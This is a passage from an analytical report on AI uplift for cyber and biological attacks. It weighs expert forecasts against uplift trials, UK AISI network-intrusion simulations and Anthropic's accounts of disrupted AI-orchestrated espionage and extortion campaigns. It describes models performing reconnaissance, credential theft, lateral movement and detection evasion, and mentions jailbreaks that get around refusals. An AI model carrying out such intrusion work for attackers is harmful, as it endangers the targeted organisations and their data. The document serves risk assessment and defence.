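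The main reply is that novices far outnumber highly skilled people. Righetti's central estimates imply that 200,000 people could make a known virus. If models multiplied that number by 1.32, the trial's pooled estimate for the core sequence, another 64,000 people could do so. The trial's participants and tasks differ from Righetti's, so this figure only indicates the scale of the effect. Highly skilled people also have less room to improve. The twelve experts Righetti cites gave them a 55–75% chance of success without AI, and no tool can raise even the lowest of those estimates by more than a factor of 1.8.

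That reply works for known viruses. Few specialists could design a new agent, so the success rate of trained people also starts near zero for that task and could rise many times over. Anthropic has separate risk thresholds for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons and for replacing the rare expertise that a new weapon would need. A trial of novices is relevant to the first threshold but provides almost no evidence about the second. Righetti's model also includes factors other than the number of capable people, so a small group of experts could matter more if its members were more likely to cause an epidemic.

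There is hardly any evidence on how much models help trained people with laboratory work. In every Anthropic trial with biologists described here, the participants produced a document, and no group had more than 16 people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges the company to recruit more experts if it plans to keep relying on such trials. According to METR, laboratory trials with experts are slow to appear because teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define for original research than for an established method, and the work needs closer oversight, since its results could be dangerous.

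Such a trial would also have the opposite statistical problem from Active Site's. If two-thirds of experts complete a known procedure without AI, even a perfect model can raise the completion rate by only half, to 100%. The investigators would have to measure time saved or choose a task that most experts fail without AI.

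## Cyber attack steps: expert estimates against simulated networks and real intrusions

Cyber attacks are easier to test than laboratory work because a model can attack a simulated network without volunteers or lab equipment, and criminals and spies already use models against real targets. Models have been better than officials expected at moving through a network after a break-in, although few attackers seem to use them for that. Comparing estimates with results is less rigorous here than for the Active Site trial, because nobody seems to have formally scored a published set of expert cyber estimates against results.

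### Turning a benchmark result into a probability

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked security experts what a benchmark result implies about one step of an attack. The benchmark, Cybench, has 40 exercises, most of which require the solver to defeat a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Each exercise's difficulty is measured by its "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed to solve it.

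In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing to get into a large American company, installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or money. The experts judged only the malware step, assuming that the phishing had worked and that the group had full use of the model. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the group's chance of success without a model at 25%. For each of five exercises, the experts then estimated the chance of success if that exercise were the hardest one the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per exercise, including a short discussion.

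Of twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misread the question. The other five worked in two separate groups, and these are the averages of their final answers:

| Hardest exercise the model can solve, by first solve time | Group A (3 people) | Group B (2 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
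| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the estimates as 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that had mastered Cybench. The second range is wide mainly because the groups disagreed. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that few criminals know how to use a model well, and that the exercises are isolated puzzles while real malware work involves many connected problems.

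Five people are too few to represent the views of security specialists. The question also left out how strong the company's defences were, how long the group had, and how skilled it was with language models, all of which participants asked about. Each participant could reasonably assume something different, so no single result would prove any of them right.

The condition for the highest estimates has probably been met. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing simulated tasks that take experts more than eight hours. The expert times for these tasks are not directly comparable with Cybench's, which come from the fastest team, but the hardest exercise the panel considered was no longer too hard for the best models. Nobody has measured how often criminal groups with such a model complete the malware step, so the 72% and 38% estimates remain untested.

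### Nine models of an attack

SaferAI, the organisation behind the pilot, extended the method later that year in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. It divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics". These include initial access (getting into a network), lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others) and privilege escalation (gaining more powerful access rights).

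Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. Of the 43 specialists approached, nine took part, giving two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average. But the humans expected AI to raise total risk much more, in some cases over ten times as much, because they gave higher estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers.

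To find out which stages gained most from AI, Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of the proportional gains. If AI raises the success rate of stage *i* from *B*ᵢ to *U*ᵢ, and no stage gets worse, that stage's share of the overall gain is

ln(*U*ᵢ/*B*ᵢ) / Σⱼ ln(*U*ⱼ/*B*ⱼ).

If AI raises one stage's success rate from 25% to 35% and another's from 60% to 66%, the first stage accounts for 78% of the gain. A stage that already succeeds 85% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.18, so the researchers did not ask about AI's effect on such stages.

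The summary lists three tactics that gained most from AI: execution (running malicious code), impact (damage such as encrypting files) and initial access. The detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. But the pattern varied between scenarios, and in some, AI lowered the chance of initial access.

With the AI of late 2025, total risk also fell in two scenarios: ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Part of the fall was an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of its extreme values. Murray and colleagues call all these results illustrative and advise against treating them as forecasts.

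### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing protected data from an internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

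In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a large improvement on such simulations. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*, which relays AISI's figures. If that average covers the same ten attempts, the seven failed attempts averaged almost 18 steps.

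A later version of the same model finished six of ten attempts in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that the later version completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts per checkpoint give only a rough success rate. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

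Small gains in reliability per step have a large effect over many steps, as in Anthropic's protocol-writing trials. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of attempts would require 96.3% reliability per step, and 60% would require 98.4%.

The result weakens one of Group B's arguments, because the model solved many connected problems in sequence, not just isolated puzzles. But AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, and the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the simulation provides no evidence about initial access and little about evading detection. The outcome also depends on the computing budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance would probably keep improving with more.

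### A fitted trend is not an expert forecast

AISI also tracks the length of self-contained cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised its estimate, finding that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

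Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI puts the task length for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. At the faster rate, that would have grown to about 40 minutes by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the following April. But Mythos Preview completed all six tasks in the suite that were longer than eight hours, on every attempt. The suite had no tasks long enough to show where the model's reliability would drop.

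The estimate of 4.7 months does not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out a single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The measurements are weaker for the longest tasks because AISI has few human timings for the top six. AISI says it is unclear whether the two new models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

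None of this counts as an expert error. AISI fitted a curve to past results and says that the curve is not a prediction. The SaferAI panels gave probabilities conditional on a level of capability and did not say when a model would reach it. But extrapolation can fail in the same direction as the virology forecasts, since an analyst who relied on recent data instead of her own judgment would still have underestimated model capabilities in April 2026.

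### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

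According to Anthropic, the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. It surveyed targets, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and other credentials, moved through networks and sorted stolen data by value. People chose the targets and built the system that directed the model. They also decided when to go from surveying to attacking, whether to use the stolen credentials, and which data to take. In two examples Anthropic gives, the model worked for one to six hours and the operator for two to twenty minutes.

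The model also made serious mistakes. Its reports included credentials that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. This supports the simulated experts' view that AI can hinder a skilled attacker. Their conclusion that it would make espionage less effective overall is harder to accept, since the group used the model across nearly the whole operation. The comparison is loose, though, because SaferAI's scenario concerned the most capable states and this group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools.

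The 80–90% figure warrants caution because Anthropic inferred it from its own records of the group's activity, and the report names no victims and includes no technical indicators that outsiders could use to check the account. The figure also depends on what counts as tactical work. It largely excludes building the system and choosing targets, which may have taken most of the human effort.

Even if the figure is exact, it does not measure uplift. A well-funded group might have made the same break-ins with more staff, in which case the model mainly saved labour. SaferAI distinguishes "efficacy uplift", the change in an attack's chance of success, from "volume uplift", the change in the number of attacks. If a model lets a group attack five times as many organisations at the same success rate, efficacy uplift is zero, but there are five times as many victims.

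### Cases since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage, including to move laterally through networks and keep its malware undetected. People intervened mainly to adjust the automated process.

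The criminal cases are just as relevant because the attackers had no state backing. Anthropic suspects several of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also obtained credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another case, attackers used one stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop also highlights a case in which Chinese undergraduates used Claude to produce exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

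In all of these intrusions, the attackers used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines rather than its strongest models. They automated much of an operation without a model at the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample: 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and 84% had used it to evade defences. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. Between the first and second halves of that period, developing attack tools became less common and some activities inside networks became more common.

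Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Users who sought help with lateral movement had higher risk scores on average, partly because the score gives such activity a high weight. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. The data record what they asked for, which may differ from what they achieved.

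### Whether the limiting stages gave way

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the clearest early judgment about individual attack stages. Its official assessment rated how much AI would help three types of attacker over the next two years, in words rather than as a panel's numerical estimates.

| Stage | Most capable states | Other skilled groups | Less skilled attackers | Later evidence |
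|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Some | Almost autonomous in the 2025 campaign |
| Phishing and passwords | Some | Some | Significant | Largely automated in the Russian-linked operation |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate | 67% of banned accounts developed malware |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None | Done by the model in the 2025 campaign, but sought by only 6.5% of banned accounts |
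| Exfiltration (removing data) | Some | Some | Some | Model extracted and sorted data in 2025, with human approval |

The NCSC expected malware development, vulnerability research and lateral movement to keep relying on human expertise in the near term, according to Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI*. Lateral movement is the best test of this forecast because the expected uplift was lowest there. In the 2025 campaign, within the forecast's two-year period, a model did most of the lateral movement, while people approved the use of stolen credentials. A few months after the period ended, the 32-step simulation showed that a model could move laterally on its own through an undefended network.

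So AI overcame the barrier technically, somewhat sooner than the NCSC expected, but the NCSC's judgment may still have been right for the typical attacker. The 6.5% figure does not settle this, because attackers who never get into a network have no use for help moving through it. If only one in ten of the banned users had got into a network, 6.5% would mean that most of those who did used the model to move through it.

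The evidence on malware is also ambiguous. Attackers clearly find models useful for writing it, but even heavy use may have only a small effect on their success. In the SaferAI pilot, one expert thought that a model able to solve the 42-minute exercise would not help malware escape detection. Attackers now often ask models for help evading detection, and Anthropic describes one group that automated it. These attackers had stronger models than the one the expert was considering, so he may have been right about that model.

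SaferAI's ranking of attack stages looks quite different from the record of how banned users used AI. Lateral movement and privilege escalation were among the tactics that gained most in SaferAI's models, but relatively few banned users sought help with them. Defence evasion was the most common use in the record, but SaferAI sometimes left it out or treated it as certain to succeed, to avoid counting it twice. It sometimes did the same with tool preparation, and accounted for failures by lowering the number of attacks instead. The ranking and the record can both be right, because occasional help with a step that holds attackers back can matter more than constant help with an easy one.

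Expectations about who would benefit have held up less well. In its later assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC thought only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Anthropic reports that the operating model of the 2025 campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. "Full potential" is vague enough that the NCSC could still be right about the most advanced operations.

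None of these assessments treated checking whether the model's claims were true as a separate step, although this was a limit in the 2025 campaign, where people had to check its results. A panel that estimates only the conventional stages of an attack has nowhere to record this problem.

The sceptics' best evidence is that little has visibly changed. Epoch AI reports their argument that the launch of GPT-5.5 led to no cyber catastrophe, even though the model matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence against a steady rise in ordinary break-ins, which would not look like a catastrophe.

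### What would make a cyber forecast scorable

The SaferAI estimates are hard to score even in principle. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests language models as members of expert panels, points out that the probability of an attack succeeding under stated assumptions is a rate, and almost any single outcome is compatible with many rates. The paper therefore checks its simulated panels against benchmark results and two earlier human elicitations. Even if a simulated panel agrees with a human one, both could be wrong.

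Scoring expert predictions would require a repeatable test with fixed conditions. The new simulations with active defences that AISI is building would suit this well. Before the first run, a panel of experts could predict how many of ten attempts will reach each milestone, given a named model, a computing budget and a described set of defences. Comparing the predictions with the results would show whether attempts failed at the steps the experts thought hardest.

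Measuring uplift would instead require a trial with teams of people, and its size would depend on which disagreement it was meant to settle. With 30 teams using a strong model, a count of successes would distinguish Group A's 72% from Group B's 38% about 97% of the time. A trial would need roughly 330 teams in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35%, the top of the panel's estimate for early-2025 models.

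Experts could also take an easy test based on real misuse by predicting what share of the accounts Anthropic bans in the next year will have used its models for lateral movement, starting from the known 6.5%. Anthropic would have to keep its selection and classification rules the same, because otherwise better detection could raise the figure without any change in what attackers do.

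## What the record of attacks can say about risk forecasts

Computer break-ins are common enough to count, but nobody is known to have killed 100,000 people with a biological weapon. The record of past attacks can therefore hardly be used to correct forecasts of such an event, even though those forecasts matter a great deal for policy.

### How slowly quiet years add up

Suppose someone considers two medians from the 2025 FRI survey equally likely to be the true annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic: the baseline of 0.3%, and the 1.5% that experts gave if models matched the best team of virologists. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% on the lower figure and 98.5% on the higher. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988. The number of quiet years needed to shift the odds tenfold is

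*n* = ln 10 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 190.

One quiet year lowers her probability for the higher figure from 50% to 49.7%, and ten lower it to 47%.

One epidemic would offset the evidence from about 133 quiet years, because it is five times as probable on the higher figure. But people might not agree that humans caused it. The companion forecast counted accidental releases as well as attacks, and specialists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament would count an outbreak as 0.3 of an event if a panel gave a 30% chance that it had started in a laboratory. A dispute over one outbreak could therefore affect the estimate more than decades without an outbreak.

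The record of attacks cannot narrow the range in Righetti's model either. He puts the annual probability of an epidemic caused by an individual or very small group at 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. It would take about 166 years without such an epidemic to shift the odds between the two ends of that interval tenfold in favor of the low end. His estimate rises to about 1.0% if AI models can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed his report gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is reassuring, but they were judging much the same evidence.

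Forecasts of smaller attacks are easier to check. In the 2022 tournament, biorisk experts expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and superforecasters expected two. If attacks occurred at a steady rate, the chance of a decade without one would be about 30% under the experts' forecast and 49% under the superforecasters'. Participants disagreed about whether to include attempts in the base rate, the past frequency of such events. Most counted only successes, so their base rate was zero for most of the questions. Counting attempts provides more data, but forecasters then have to estimate how often attempts would succeed.

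Comparing a panel's forecasts with one another can also reveal problems before the outcomes are known. The biorisk experts' median forecast was that no biological attack would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. Yet they gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, compared with the superforecasters' 4%. The experts' two answers could be consistent, since an engineered pathogen could also escape by accident, but Williams suggests that respondents may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a catastrophe could happen.

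### The Lugar survey of 2005

One older set of expert forecasts covered a period that has now ended. In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported separate estimates for four kinds of attack.

| Attack in the question | Median over five years | Median over ten years |
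|---|---|---|
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 10% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 15% | 15% |
| Terrorist "dirty bomb" affecting a major portion of a city | 25% | 40% |

Lugar also wrote that the responses suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. Righetti repeats the 50% as the experts' estimate, but no question asked about the combined risk. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, say that no combination of the averages or medians produces these figures. Treating the four kinds of attack as independent comes close, however. For five years, the medians give

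1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 48%,

and for ten years they give 67%. Lugar himself warned that the risks were not independent, so this calculation is only a plausible source of his numbers. If the risks tend to rise and fall together, the combined risk is lower.

The ten-year median for a chemical attack is probably wrong, because it equals the five-year median even though the average rose from 20% to 30%. Booker and colleagues read the chart as showing that only 35 of 80 respondents answered below 20%, so the median should be at least 20%. With that correction, the ten-year calculation gives 69%.

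Booker and colleagues report that none of the four kinds of attack had happened by the time they wrote. For chemical attacks, that claim depends on what counts as "major". Insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007, though the explosions caused most of the deaths. Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, but the question covered only attacks by terrorists.

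The experts' median estimates, again assuming independence, imply a 52% chance of no attack in the first five years, so the years without an attack do not show that the experts were badly wrong. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, suggested in December 2009 that the next year would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. That treats a 10% or 25% chance as a prediction that the attack will happen. Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor, partly because only 2–5% of them answered zero to the five-year questions. This standard is too strict, since an answer of zero means that an attack is impossible.

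A longer period provides a somewhat better test. If the five-year medians had applied to each of the three five-year periods up to 2020, the chance of no attack of any kind would have been 14%. The medians were therefore probably too high, but the record does not rule them out. For biological attacks alone, the chance of no attack would have been 73%, so the record is only a weak test of that estimate. Four respondents were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years, and the record shows they were wrong.

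Forecasts in words can be even harder to check. In 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress said that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). The forecast set no minimum number of casualties. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. The commission may well have been right if small poisonings count, but it was probably wrong if only mass-casualty attacks do.

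Researchers nevertheless kept citing the Lugar figures for years. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that had cited the survey by mid-2023, and only 14 of them explicitly criticised its methods or results.

### People who sought help from AI

In the best-documented cases, people seeking AI help with attacks wanted to make explosives. US prosecutors say Michael Gann of Long Island built bombs with guidance from AI and took them to Manhattan, intending to set them off. Newser's *With Help of AI, Man Built 7 Bombs in NYC Plot* (2025) reports that he also used online guides, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. If the allegations are true, he completed the construction step but not the attack.

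India's National Investigation Agency alleges that a man accused over the Red Fort car bombing, which killed 11 people, used ChatGPT to research how to build rocket bombs. According to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), the agency describes him as the group's in-house engineer and says he tested such bombs in forests. The alleged research concerned a different weapon from the car bomb that killed the victims. The case is therefore evidence that he sought help from ChatGPT, and perhaps that he got as far as testing, but not that ChatGPT made the fatal attack possible.

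Black Eagle Group's *Intelligence Brief // THREAT-INTEL-2026-004* (2026), an anonymous and unverified report, compares Gann with Matthew Livelsberger and Guy Bartkus, who each set off an explosion in the United States in 2025. According to the brief, Livelsberger was trained and used AI mostly for planning and logistics, while the other two used it for basic technical knowledge. The pattern is plausible, but three cases from such a source cannot establish it.

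The brief identifies the main gap in the evidence, which is how often untrained people built bombs using ordinary web searches before 2022. Without that baseline, the cases show that attackers use AI, but they don't show that it makes them more successful. If a third of adults ask chatbots for help with everyday tasks, roughly a third of bomb makers might do so too, even if the answers didn't help them.

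The record is thinner for biological and chemical weapons, and there seems to be no documented case in which AI helped with a completed attack of either kind. The case of the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 shows that trained people may seek such help and that a company can detect some of them, but it does not show whether those scientists would have succeeded.

Some older cases suggest where attempts fail. The ricin plots that GNET describes caused no mass casualties because the perpetrators generally made crude preparations of very low purity. Production was therefore a limiting step even for a poison that is much simpler to make than a virus. In other cases, outsiders cannot tell which step failed. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes a ricin suspect whom prosecutors did not charge with possessing the poison, possibly because investigators found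 no significant amount. He may have lacked the skill to extract it, or the police may have reached him first. No public information shows that anyone was investigating him for terrorism beforehand, and the National Academies treat the case as an example of luck.

Many attempts probably never appear in any record. Someone who gives up after getting a useless answer from a chatbot leaves nothing for a court to examine, and a model running on a private computer sends no logs to its developer. Changes in reporting can also create a false trend. If investigators find evidence of AI use in 10% of 100 plots one year and in 40% of 200 plots a few years later, the number of known cases rises from 10 to 80, although the number of plots has only doubled.

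Safeguards make an absence of attacks still harder to interpret, because it could mean that models are of little use to attackers or that refusals and screening stop the people the models would have helped. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline, if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. It would take about 2,300 years without an epidemic to shift the odds between an annual risk of 0.3% and one of 0.4% by a factor of ten, so the absence of epidemics could not in practice distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one with good safeguards.

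### Whether experts followed their own conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast can be partly checked without an epidemic. Once the condition is met, a consistent forecaster's new estimate should match her earlier conditional one, unless she has learned something else that changes it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated what the risk would be in 2028 if an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 found that models had reached the threshold. The model o3 had reached it by April 2025, almost a year earlier. Reaching it early should, if anything, have raised the forecast for 2028, because models would have longer to improve.

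The panel should also have been surprised that the condition was true. If one forecaster had given both medians, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if the condition was true, then learning that it was true should have raised her estimate fivefold. She could have given the condition at most a 20% chance, because a higher chance of a 1.5% risk would push her overall estimate above 0.3%. If she put the risk at 0.2% without the condition, she must have given the condition only about an 8% chance.

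The companion forecast later in 2025 shows no such rise. Parry and colleagues again asked about 2028, and the median was still 0.3%. This could have several innocent explanations.

The 77 respondents were a different panel, so the two medians don't show that any individual failed to revise their estimate. The respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%. But chance differences in who took part are unlikely to fully explain the gap between the medians. At most 19 of the 77 answered above 1%. If half the population they came from would say 1.5% or more, fewer than one in 100,000 samples would have so few answers above 1%. The larger share of superforecasters in the second panel doesn't explain the gap either, since superforecasters in the first survey answered similarly to the experts.

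The companion forecast also defined the outcome more broadly. It included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage even if they killed fewer people, which should have raised its estimate.

A better explanation is that many respondents didn't know models had reached the threshold, and so had no reason to move from the baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced it in July 2025, before the companion forecast, but a virologist who doesn't follow AI could easily have missed the news.

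Other forecasters may have known about the benchmark result and concluded that it meant less than they had imagined. That is a legitimate reason not to revise their estimate, but it implies that their original conditional forecast was too high. Stricter protections at AI companies could also have lowered the estimate, although the large reduction in the 2025 FRI survey also depended on legally required DNA screening.

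The first panel's answers suggest that its members did not distinguish carefully between the conditions. Their median risk estimate was 1.5% if models matched the best team on a written test, but 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Medians are imprecise and the difference is small, but the second figure should have been much higher, because that condition means non-experts can actually do the work. Respondents may have treated each condition as a general sign that AI had become dangerous. If so, a benchmark result without any visible danger would not have prompted them to revise their estimates.

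Respondents to the companion forecast reacted more consistently to the Active Site trial's low success rates. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. If the 35 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, the probability of 26 or more lowering them would be 0.3%. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but this is weaker evidence than the individual changes because Parry and colleagues give the original median for all 77 respondents as 0.3% in their text and 0.2% in a footnote. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

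A small reduction in the risk forecast was reasonable. Respondents' median risk estimate was 0.3% if only 5% of novices succeeded in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and the actual result in the LLM arm was 5.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a repeat in which 25% of the LLM arm and 5% of the Internet arm finished, a fivefold uplift. The median risk rose about 2.3-fold, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If novices' success affects only a share *s* of the total risk, and that part grows in proportion to their success, a fivefold uplift multiplies the total by 1 + 4*s*, so a 2.3-fold increase implies that *s* is about one-third. At a 50% success rate, ten times the original 5%, the median was 1.3%, which implies nearly the same share (0.37). The rest of the risk would come from sources that such a trial does not measure, such as laboratory accidents, states and trained specialists. These are ratios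 of rounded medians, so the close match could be partly luck, but the second panel's answers fit together much better than the first panel's.

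## How much weight expert estimates should get

People who must decide on safeguards before trial results are available have to rely partly on expert estimates. They could use what is known about earlier errors to correct new estimates for bias, give more weight to the people who forecast best, or give measured results more weight than opinions. There are enough cases so far to test each approach, but only roughly.

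### Correcting for bias

No single correction works for all expert estimates, because experts expected too much of AI in the Active Site trial and too little on the VCT. Scaling down every prediction to correct for the trial would move the panel's date for the VCT, already about five years too late, even later, while scaling up every prediction to correct for the VCT would raise a 27% forecast that was already five times too high.

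Separate corrections for each kind of judgment avoid this problem, but very few cases support them.

| Judgment | Error so far | Correction it suggests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date when a model reaches a benchmark score | Too late | Earlier dates | Two surveys, affected by the same surge in AI progress |
| Novices' laboratory success without AI | Too high for the core sequence | Lower rates | One trial |
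| Novices' laboratory success with AI | Much too high | Much lower rates | The same trial |
| AI's help with moving through a network | Too low | More help | One official assessment, in words |
| Annual risk of a large epidemic | Unknown | None | None |

One trial gives only a rough correction for later expert forecasts. The panel's median forecast for the LLM arm implied odds of success about 6.75 times those observed in the trial. Suppose a new panel, unaware of that trial, predicts that 40% of novices will succeed in a similar one. Dividing its odds by 6.75 gives a corrected forecast of 9%. But the true success rate in the first trial could have been anywhere from 1.4% to 12.8%, so the right divisor could be between about 2.5 and 26. Even if the new panel has exactly the same bias as the old one, the corrected forecast could therefore range from 2.5% to 21%.

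Forecasters who know about an earlier miss may also have already corrected for it. After seeing the trial's results, the median respondent predicted 7% for a repeat in 2026. Dividing those odds by 6.75 would give 1.1%, which is implausibly low for a trial with better models. Something similar may have happened in a May survey by METR (2026) about how much AI increases the value of people's work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that they had in mind earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains. To correct a forecast, an analyst therefore has to know which earlier results the forecaster had seen.

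### Forecasts of treatment effects in general

Overestimating how well something will work is common outside AI too. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect.

DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts. The simplest way is to multiply the predicted effect by a number below one, estimated from earlier studies. The panel's medians for the Active Site trial implied a gain of 15 percentage points, but the upper end of the trial's interval was 6.9. Bringing the forecast inside the interval would have required a multiplier below 0.46.

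Shrinking estimates also helps in planning a trial. Active Site's investigators assumed a gain of 21.6 points and needed about 75 people per arm. If they had halved the assumed gain and kept everything else the same, they would have needed about 265 per arm. A trial that large would have been expensive, but the calculation would have shown them that a trial of 153 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

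Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) suggest another way to get a realistic figure: thinking about how the effect varies between people before guessing its average. For example, suppose 10% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 65% would fail whatever advice they got. A model can help only the remaining 25%. If it helps half of them finish, the gain is 12.5 percentage points. A forecaster who thinks only about how good the model is could easily forget the 65% it can't help.

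### The software developers

The closest parallel to the Active Site trial is METR's trial of software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

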